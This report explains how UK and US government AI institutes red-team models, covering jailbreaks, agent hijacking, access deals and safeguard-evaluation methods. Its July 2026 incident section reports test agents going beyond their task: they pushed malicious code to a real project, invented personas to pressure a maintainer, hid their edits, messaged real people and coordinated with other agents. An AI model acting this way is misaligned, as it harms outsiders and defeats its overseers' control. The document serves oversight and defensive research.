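# How Government AI Institutes Build, Check and Report Jailbreak Attacks

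## What government institutes test when they try to break an AI model

Government red-teaming means attacking an AI model's safeguards, with permission, to learn how well they hold. Safeguards are the measures that stop users from getting harmful help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon or breaking into a company's network. The red team records what it took to get through and tells the developer. Most of this work is published by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which changed its name again in autumn 2026.

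### Jailbreaks and the safeguards in their way

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. For example, an AI homework tutor trained not to write pupils' essays politely refuses when a pupil asks for one on the Tudors. The pupil then rewords the request, asking the tutor to play a teacher who is preparing a specimen answer for the class, and the same model writes the essay.

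One essay doesn't show that the pupil's framing works reliably. A model can answer the same input differently from one run to the next, so the pupil may have been lucky, and a framing that works for the Tudors may fail for photosynthesis. If the same framing produces essays on almost any subject, including subjects the pupil never tried while developing it, it is a universal jailbreak. Testers care about universal jailbreaks because someone planning serious harm usually needs answers to many related questions, and a universal jailbreak means they don't have to find a new one for each question.

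Commercial AI services often have several safeguards. Developers train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Many also run safety classifiers, which are separate models that check the user's input or the model's output and block whatever they classify as harmful. Users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers may lose their accounts. Staff or automated systems also review stored conversations later. This is too late to stop an answer, but it can reveal a pattern of misuse and lead to a fix. In the tutor's case, a classifier might block a finished essay before it reaches the pupil, the school might suspend the pupil after the fifth attempt, and a teacher reading the week's logs might spot the trick.

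A jailbreak result means little unless the reader knows which layers of defence were running. An attack that gets past the model's refusals may still be blocked by a classifier, and one that gets past both may still get the attacker's account banned. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the developer's classifiers, bans and reviews no longer apply, and users can retrain the model until it stops refusing. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of UK AISI's red team, reported much less progress on safeguards for models that attackers can alter directly than on safeguards for closed models.

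### Capability, safeguards and hijacking

News coverage tends to run together three kinds of test that answer different questions.

Capability testing measures what a model can do. UK AISI has had models answer expert-written chemistry and biology questions, solve hacking puzzles and carry out software tasks. Safeguard testing measures whether a user can get the model to use an ability that the developer has tried to block. The tutor may write excellent essays (a capability) and refuse nearly every pupil who asks for one (a safeguard), and testers can't predict either result from the other.

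Testing a model's safeguards overlaps with testing what it can do, which is part of why people confuse the two. A model that refuses a dangerous question scores the same as a model that does not know the answer. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* therefore includes breaking safeguards among the methods for finding out what a model can do. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is hard to interpret unless the testers say whether they got past the refusals first.

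An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can read email, browse or run programs on a user's behalf. In agent hijacking, an outsider plants instructions in an email, file or website that the agent will read. The user is innocent, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* attributes the weakness to agents receiving trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single stream, without a clear boundary between them. To test for it, testers give the agent a legitimate task, plant an instruction in material it will read, and count a hijacking if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

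More capable models are not reliably harder to hijack. CAISI worked with UK AISI, the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers to analyse a public contest to attack 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and that this was not consistently related to capability, so a buyer cannot judge an agent's security from its benchmark scores.

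Red-teaming can serve any of these purposes. UK AISI describes two forms that use subject experts. In one, the expert works through fixed steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, to see how far the model helps. In the other, the expert starts from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and explores. Both give more detail than automated questions, but they take experts a lot of time, cover a narrower range, and usually try each scenario only once.

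### The institutes

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK's AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as weapons development, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

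AISI is large for a body of its kind. It gives its budget as £66 million a year and counts more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Developers give the institute access by agreement. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story, reports that the institute has no regulatory power and that its researchers do not learn how the top models are trained.

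The American body also dates from November 2023, when the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes a shift in emphasis towards American competitiveness and foreign threats. In late September 2026 a presidential order required federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the centre is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Most of its published testing carries the name CAISI.

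CAISI has a small budget and staff. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the year's total nearer $15 million by adding half of a two-year government loan. It also says that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff, which implies that CAISI has a few dozen.

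NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes the centre as a research unit that reports to the NIST director and works with companies on a voluntary basis. Its Agent Security team covers jailbreaking and hijacking. No statute sets out the centre's duties, but in June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write them into law, with funding of $20 million a year.

The centre's independence and output are both in doubt. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the centre had no permanent director, that the government had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, and that it had stopped publishing its research. According to Transformer, its model assessments were halted in June. A joint assessment with UK AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 still came out in July, and NIST has since issued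 guidance under the CAISSI name on preparing for incidents during training and testing. But the Kimi K3 study dealt with hacking capability and the guidance is advice to developers, so neither shows how well American models resist attack.

Elsewhere, governments have published more about how to red-team than about attacks of their own.

- **Japan.** The country's AI Safety Institute issued a *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* in 2024. It is a handbook for organisations planning their own exercises and reports no attacks on named models.
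- **Singapore.** The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, ran a challenge in late 2024 in which people from nine Asian countries probed chatbots for cultural bias. These were real attacks, aimed at stereotypes and not at weapons or hacking.
- **European Union.** The AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which does have legal powers over developers. Its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how makers of the most capable models should test them and when to bring in outside evaluators. The code is guidance and contains no attacks by the Office.
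- **Canada, South Korea and Australia.** All three appear chiefly in joint work. They took part in a multi-country exercise on testing agents, published in July 2025, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Australia's institute is the newest, and in May 2026 it agreed to share evaluation methods and findings with UK AISI.

The Star also lists China, France and India among the countries with similar institutes. Many of these institutes meet through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which last convened in Seoul in July 2026, according to AISI. The network publishes agreed practices and open questions about evaluation in general, so readers will find jailbreak results mostly in the work of the British and American institutes.

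### The May 2024 test

UK AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, in a post titled *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI: May update*. That April, the institute had tested five language models already in public use. It withheld their names and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The safeguard results covered all of them except Yellow.

The testers asked each model openly harmful questions, both directly and with an attack built for that model. By the institute's account, the attacks were fairly basic, needing at most a few steps that a helper model could automate, and they went through the ordinary interface that outside programmers use. The testers tuned each attack on a small set of questions and then measured it on others they had held back. Without that separation, a high score might have shown only that the attack worked on the questions used to tune it.

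Some questions came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The rest came from a private set asking for information that hardly anyone needs for an innocent purpose. An automated grader and human experts judged whether each answer complied. The institute reported results for both the first answer and the most compliant of five.

Without an attack, most models complied fairly rarely, though Green answered up to 28% of the private questions. With an attack, all four complied at least once in five tries on almost every question. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* (2024) gives the range as 90% to 100%. Counting any success in five tries favours the attacker, but it is fair because a real attacker can also ask five times.

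A model's compliance with harmful requests is weak evidence of danger if the attack also makes its answers unreliable. The testers checked for this by applying the same attacks to harmless questions on related subjects, and found no substantial loss of accuracy. This evidence is indirect because the institute had no answer key it could report against for the harmful questions, so nobody scored those answers for correctness.

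The exercise also barely covered account bans or later review, and the institute listed further layers of safeguards as future work. Because the models were labelled by colour, customers could not tell which company had done worse. Still, the design had most of the parts that later tests refined: attacks fitted to the target, held-out questions, repeated attempts and a check on the quality of the answers. The main finding has also lasted in a weaker form. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reported that safeguards had improved by December 2025, but that UK AISI could still find a way past those of every system it had tested.

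### Why a state would build this skill itself

Developers already run their own red teams and hire outside firms. The best reason for a government to pay for another team is its access to secret information. Working out which answers would really help someone build a weapon takes detailed knowledge of routes to harm and of the people who might follow them, and much of that knowledge is classified. Without it, a private tester could hire equally good attackers and still not know which of their successful attacks mattered. According to UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the wider national security community.

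Politicians justify government testing by its independence. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Sunak told the New York Times. A public body has no product to sell and can choose which risks to examine. But its independence is limited while access is voluntary, because a company that dislikes the results can stop cooperating. A body independent of industry may still be subject to political influence, as the reports about CAISI's ties to the White House suggest.

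A government team can also compare different companies' models, while a developer's staff can rarely test rivals' unreleased ones. *State of Jailbreaks* reports that some providers' latest models take about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. A developer that knows only its own figure cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind. Ministers can see from this range that better protection is already achievable, and ask the weaker companies why they lack it.

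## Getting access to models and permission to attack them

A government team can attack only the version of a model it can access, and the developer usually decides which version that is. Developers' terms of use generally forbid customers from bypassing the safeguards, so the team needs the developer's permission as well as an account. The kind of access also affects what a result means. Breaking a model from a customer's account shows what an ordinary customer could do, whereas a team that has seen the design of the safeguards is testing what a better-informed attacker could do.

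### From a customer's account to the model's weights

An ordinary public account gives testers the same access most attackers start with. They face the model's refusals, the classifiers, account bans and later reviews together, so this is the most realistic test of the whole system. But when no answer arrives, testers often can't tell whether the model refused or a classifier blocked it. The developer can also change any of these safeguards at any time without telling them. And testers have to wait until the model is released, when attackers can use it too.

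Bans make some methods impractical from an ordinary customer account. The New York Times describes UK AISI's red team bombarding a chatbot with thousands of automated prompts until it gave a recipe for anthrax. A customer who tried this would probably lose the account long before getting the recipe. A developer can exempt the testers' accounts from bans, which lets them find jailbreaks that would get an ordinary attacker banned dozens of times. The result then leaves out the price of replacement accounts, the delay in opening them and the chance that the developer would notice the pattern. Testers can give readers some idea of these obstacles by reporting how many of their requests the classifiers flagged.

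Access before release gives the developer time to fix what the team finds. In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The New York Times reports that AISI published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The tested version may differ from the one customers get. For some tests in 2025 AISI used a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5, meaning a copy from one point in the model's development. A developer may add a classifier in the final week before release, or retrain the model and undo an earlier fix. Testers also learn little before release about how well bans and reviews of stored conversations work, because the model has few or no users.

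Developers "frequently" provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This helps testers measure capabilities and lets a red team test each layer of safeguards separately. Testers can see how well the model's own refusals hold when only the classifiers are off. They can also get the model's best answers with all safeguards off and compare them with the answers a jailbreak produces.

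A test run with the safeguards off cannot show how hard they are to beat. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network on every completed run. The cyber safeguards were off, so the result does not show what a paying customer could get the same models to do.

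Some developers also explain how their safeguards work. In autumn 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described voluntary work with the British and American institutes, and Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that AISI had highlighted the "deep system access" that developers provided. CyberScoop lists models, classifiers and training data among what the companies shared. With this knowledge a red team can target the likely weak points directly. Its attacks therefore reasonably approximate those of a disloyal employee, or of a well-funded group with months to experiment, but they are a poor guide to how long an outsider would need. The red team's knowledge may also be incomplete, since seeing some training data is not enough to know how a company trained its model.

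The deepest access is to the weights, the numbers that make up the model. With a copy on its own machines, an institute can do whatever a determined user of an open-weight model can do, including retraining it, and nobody can cut the test short. In October 2026 AISI published a test of this kind on open-weight models that work with proteins. It found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data was an effective safeguard but might not survive further training. Testers working through a developer's interface might never have found that weakness. However, a test on downloaded weights misses any classifiers and bans added by the companies that host the model for customers.

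Developers of closed models rarely have reason to share their weights outside the company. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, matches levels of access to security risks and proposes shared tiers. The risks include leaks of intellectual property, tampering with the model and theft by state-backed hackers. Louise Marie Hurel, who co-wrote the paper, calls them "poorly mapped and inadequately standardised" in Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project, but the concern is reasonable regardless, since every outside copy or privileged login gives a thief another target.

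### Agreements and legal powers

Access in the United States depends mainly on agreements. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering research and tests both before and after release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson described those partnerships as "ongoing" under updated memoranda of understanding. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what two parties intend to do, and courts usually can't enforce it.

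By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That figure covers all kinds of evaluation, so it does not show how often the centre attacked safeguards. NIST adds that the agreements support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret knowledge of weapons or hacking that they could not type into a commercial website, but outsiders can't check the results. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group CAISI convenes of national security specialists from several agencies.

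A month later, President Trump created a separate route led by the security agencies. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models cross a secret threshold. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they release them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

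The NSA director helps set the standard and also makes the final decision under it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It recommends adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, some officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

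The White House finished the voluntary testing framework by its deadline, according to Stanciuc's 4 August report, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). The framework covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), and only participating companies may see the text, according to TMD's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Its stated subject is what models can do in a cyberattack. On that description, a model could complete the process without anyone trying to jailbreak it.

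Accounts differ on how voluntary the American system is. The order rules out turning the process into a licensing regime. But later in June, before any framework existed, the White House asked OpenAI to stagger a release, two weeks after Anthropic became subject to an export control directive. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* says that cooperation in that period did not seem "all that voluntary". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* also puts "voluntary" in inverted commas, and describes decisions about access to models as moving out of open politics and into national security.

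Congress had not settled the matter by early December 2026, when none of the three major proposals in Transformer's round-up of the strongest AI bills had become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards. Members had also introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, after OpenAI's models hacked into the start-up Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI tightens controls*.

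*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and that changing this would take legislation. AISI's voluntary agreements include a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, announced in December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, that explicitly includes testing safeguards. In October 2026 ministers promised amendments to a cyber security bill, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The amendments deal with reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents, and would not obviously give AISI a right to test anything.

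The European Union is the exception. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is complying with the law or investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission can demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. They apply to companies that put models on the EU market, so they are less useful for testing a model before its release.

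### The case for and against voluntary access

Supporters of voluntary access can point to its speed. The institute published its findings on Mythos six days after the announcement, which would be hard to match if it first had to serve a legal demand and wait for the reply. NIST says it drafted the American agreements to be flexible enough to respond quickly to new developments.

Companies' candour may matter more than legal power to demand access. A company compelled by law has a reason to hand over only what the law lists. Companies that expect useful advice in return have given the two institutes models without safeguards, along with details of their classifiers. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, told the New York Times that developers try to fix what his team finds and then report back. Most published attacks come from two institutes that have no legal powers, even though the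 EU has the strongest. This comparison slightly overstates the benefits of the voluntary approach, because the EU's enforcement powers are only months old.

The obvious weakness is that a developer can refuse access. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI, though it had given similar American bodies access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had received the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg story that NDTV Profit carried as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. OpenAI, by contrast, had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release. Comparing companies is hard when one company's newest model is missing.

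A developer can also suspend testing that is already under way. Reuters reported that Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of its pre-release models for "several weeks" in the summer of 2026, after Claude models had reached the internet and other systems during tests. Anthropic had a sound reason, since it was adding new safeguards, but a developer could also suspend testing for a worse reason.

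Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies". AISI regained access after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

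The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Narayan, when asked how long the arrangement would last, said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British law on access would help against a reluctant company, but in September it would have left two American companies with opposite instructions from the British and American governments, and they would probably have followed the American government. Britain therefore needs good relations with Washington whether or not it legislates. It could still pass a law that sets a minimum level of access and leave deeper access to agreement.

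### The summer 2026 incident at UK AISI

A developer's permission to attack its model doesn't cover anyone else's property. UK AISI ran into this problem in July 2026, during a test of hacking ability rather than of safeguards. It was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks, in 122 runs with seven models. The testers had given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The developers' cyber classifiers were off.

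On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff then found that an agent trying to solve the challenge had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. The agent had researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

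Agents also sent real people messages and files meant to get them to run malicious code, and planted instructions for other AI systems to find. One agent left public notes on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This is an unreliable estimate of how often the model would do so elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort and some agents built on what others had left behind. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm. OpenAI reported attack code on a public server, in a setup that did not work.

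The agents used internet access that the testers had given them, and none broke out of the sandbox, the sealed environment that separates a test from the institute's other systems. AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty task description also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules, but agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear with earlier models that this instruction was necessary. The security team caught the traffic through general monitoring, since the evaluation itself had no live monitoring.

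Anthropic disclosed three other testing incidents on 30 July and blamed a misconfigured environment at an outside evaluator. It also briefly paused its own tests of pre-release models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, reported a separate incident to it on 29 July.

### The pause and the changes

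UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. By 1 October it had made all three, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could restart most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI described this work as the first phase of a longer programme.

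- **Internet access.** Testers now have to justify giving an agent access to the internet, where the cyber ranges had previously allowed it by default. The institute already had finer controls on its other evaluations and has extended them to the ranges.
- **Monitoring.** AISI committed to watching evaluations as they run, with tools that can flag or block an action outside the task. In July the alarm came only after the agent had contacted real people.
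- **Design of the tests.** Staff now plan on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and limit in advance how far it could get. They also promised extra checks that an agent can solve each task by the intended route.

The American agencies reached similar conclusions. On 16 October CAISSI, the NSA and the US cyber defence agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test powerful agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies advise letting an agent reach only approved addresses, through a gateway that staff monitor. Before restarting agents after an incident, an organisation should check that its monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk. The agencies would let AI systems do the red-teaming only where a stray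 action could not harm critical systems, which makes it harder for teams to automate their attacks on agents.

Containment was already difficult before the incident. In April 2026, AISI described a test in which its engineers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on the institute's research platform, initially with external network access restricted, and told it to find out what it could. AISI reported that the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the full name of the person running it and pieced together a timeline of research activity. An agent that recognises a government test may behave differently in it, so a sandbox that leaks such information can make the results unreliable as well as endanger the institute.

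Tighter security can also make the tests less realistic. The July agents had internet access because real attackers have it. Without access to a tool it needs, an agent may fail at a task it could manage outside the range, leading the institute to underestimate it. Testers can put copies of common tools inside the range, but they have to guess which ones the agent will want. Simulated targets also limit what the tests can show. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the GPT-6 tests did not show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

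Because of the pause, UK AISI could not run its riskiest cyber tests for about two months, during which Anthropic and OpenAI released several new models. It continued with safer work, and on 28 September it published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

These limits affect the simplest jailbreak tests least. A team trying to make a chatbot write a dangerous recipe mainly has to keep the answer secret. To test whether a jailbroken agent would carry out a cyberattack, the team has to give it a target. The more capable the agent, the more realistic the target must be, and the harder the institute must work to keep the agent away from real ones.

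## Deciding what the safeguards must withstand

Once a team has permission to attack a model, it has to decide what would count as breaking the safeguards. Suppose a developer has promised to prevent misuse, and a tester gets the model to explain how a common computer virus spreads. The tester could reasonably report a failure, and the developer could reasonably reply that any encyclopaedia explains the same thing. In February 2025 UK AISI published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a method for settling such disputes before the test, with a short template to help developers apply it. AISI wrote the method for companies assessing their own safeguards, but a government team has to make the same decisions or find out how the developer made them.

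### The five steps

The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve. It then lists the safeguards it plans to use. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a post summarising the method, sorts them into three classes:

- **System safeguards** stop people who can already use the model from getting harmful help. Refusal training and safety classifiers belong here.
- **Access safeguards** keep attackers away from the model altogether, for example through identity checks and account bans.
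- **Maintenance safeguards** keep the refusals, classifiers and bans effective over time. Examples are rewards for reporting jailbreaks and quick fixes for the ones that turn up.

An outside tester needs a list of the safeguards to know which ones an attack has to beat. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists classifiers that block answers in real time, slower ones that look for jailbreaks afterwards, and rewards of up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. Some vetted customers can use the models without the real-time classifiers, so an attacker who stole one of their logins would bypass those classifiers.

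The third step is to gather evidence, such as the results of red-team and automated attacks, and the model's responses to existing sets of harmful questions. AISI wants outsiders either to collect some of this evidence or to assess what the developer has collected. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends testing safeguards together as well as separately, because some faults appear only when the components interact.

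Testers whose accounts are exempt from bans can still estimate how much bans would delay an attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), three of whose six authors come from AISI, applies AISI's five steps to a hypothetical developer. It suggests telling red-teamers when they would have lost an account, letting them continue, and adding a time penalty. A second team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks.

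Fourth, the developer plans when to test again, because new jailbreaks appear after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls for continual testing as attackers change their methods. Anthropic committed to reassessing its safeguards at least once a year and to acting within 30 days of learning of a change that seriously weakened its argument. Clymer and colleagues would keep the red team working while the model is on sale and give the developer a month to fix a dangerous weakness. They call the one-month limit arbitrary and say it would be too long if a jailbreak could lead to large-scale harm within days.

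Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and writes down why. AISI encourages developers to show this reasoning to outsiders and publish it, with redactions if necessary. The five steps do not set a minimum standard, so a developer could follow them all and still choose an easy one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that company's safety rules, says that for misuse safeguards it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". In May 2025 AISI addressed thresholds in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which presents the Clymer paper as one way of setting them.

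### From a policy sentence to a requirement

A usage policy lists what customers may not do. AISI's example is a ban on using the model for malicious cyber-attacks. The corresponding requirement is that the safeguards must prevent users from using the model for such attacks. A tester can check this by looking for a counter-example, but no developer could meet the requirement as it stands, because some user with enough time and money will get something useful out of the model. AISI therefore recommends that developers name the attackers they have in mind and state any other assumptions.

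A fuller requirement for the cyber-attack ban might specify the points below. The budget comes from Clymer and colleagues, and the other details are illustrative.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm covered | Practical help with breaking into a network without permission, but not general explanations of how attacks work |
| Attacker's skill | Can follow technical instructions but has never worked in security |
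| Time and money | Four weeks and less than $30,000 |
| Exchanges needed | Several dozen, across all stages of the attack |
| Failure | One jailbreak gets usable answers to at least half of the held-out questions |
| Harmless use | The safeguards block no more than 2% of ordinary security questions |

Which jailbreaks matter depends on how many exchanges an attacker needs with the model. Anthropic expects attackers to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so it concentrates on universal jailbreaks that leave the model's answers detailed and accurate. It provisionally left out attackers who need only a short session, while admitting that someone might get a plan quickly and carry it out without the model. The assumption that attackers need many queries is harder to defend for cyber-attacks, where one piece of working malicious code may be enough. The failure row would then have to include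 a single successful jailbreak, however hard it was to repeat. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is difficult to justify for harms that take only a few requests.

Anthropic did not set a numerical target for robustness, reasoning that no solid real-world statistics exist for the risk of AI-assisted weapons attacks. It instead required "significant obstacles" on the likeliest routes to harm. Anthropic acknowledges the uncertainty, but reasonable people could look at the same jailbreak and disagree about whether the obstacle was significant. The report does contain one figure that outsiders could hold the company to, which is its expectation that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available no more than one day in every five to ten.

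### Describing the attacker

Developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University. Zhang proposes specifying six attributes before testing: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang aims the proposal at open-weight models, because their developers cannot recall them after a misjudgement, but recommends it for closed models too. Each attribute can change the test. For instance, an attacker with money can buy a jailbreak, and one with time can wait for somebody to post one.

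The attacker in Clymer and colleagues' example is a novice who has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. In Anthropic's standard, the attacker is an individual or group with a basic background in science or engineering. Anthropic later described these attackers as having "relatively modest resources and expertise". A state weapons programme fits neither profile, so safeguards that meet either standard may still fail against such a programme.

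Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers who are better at evading safeguards than the novice attackers they stand in for, with at least as much money and information. This is because a novice can copy an expert's jailbreak from a website or buy one on the black market. For tests of how much a model would help an inexperienced person, AISI instead says the prompts should reflect that person's limited experience and could come from recordings of real novices. Both pieces of advice make sense, because a novice can get a jailbreak from someone else more easily than the knowledge of what to ask next.

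### Writing the questions and rubrics

Specialists in the route to harm should write the questions, and they need to know what the developer is trying to block. OpenAI gave UK AISI its internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and AISI assigned a team with expertise in both red-teaming and biosecurity. Clymer and colleagues suggest including questions from every stage of a harmful project, in the proportions a real attacker would ask them. If every question came from one stage, a jailbreak might look universal even if it failed at other stages.

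Most of the questions should need long, specific answers. AISI notes that multiple-choice questions are easy to score but that open-ended ones give a much fuller picture of what a model can do. A jailbroken model can guess the right letter, but that wouldn't help an attacker who needs working instructions. Long answers also give a classifier more to detect, so a jailbreak that gets one word past the safeguards may fail on a full page.

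Graders need a rubric to score long answers consistently. AISI has subject experts write down the essential parts of a correct answer and any acceptable alternatives, then checks its automated graders against scores from human experts. For a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, Anthropic instead gave points for details that appeared often in the answers of a model without safeguards. The score then reflects what the jailbreak released, but a mistake the model often makes can also earn a point, so an expert still has to check the list of details.

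The pass mark matters as much as the list. Two of Anthropic's questions had a pass mark of four points, but the model without safeguards averaged 4.4 points on one and 9.6 on the other. A red-teamer could therefore pass the second with less than half the detail that model usually gave. Clymer and colleagues avoid a single cut-off by grading each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards.

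Testers keep the questions secret so that developers can't tune their safeguards to them. Clymer and colleagues would also hide the method of producing the questions from the people building the safeguards. But testers reveal a question when they type it into a developer's system, so AISI wants to be able to get guarantees that the developer won't log its tests. Without logs, safeguards that depend on reviewing stored conversations can't work during the test.

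The questions may also be dangerous themselves, because a good set shows which steps experts consider crucial. Testers can use safer substitutes, but must then show that the safeguards treat them like the real questions. For example, the developer can show that it trained the safeguards to refuse both equally thoroughly.

### Testing harmless questions

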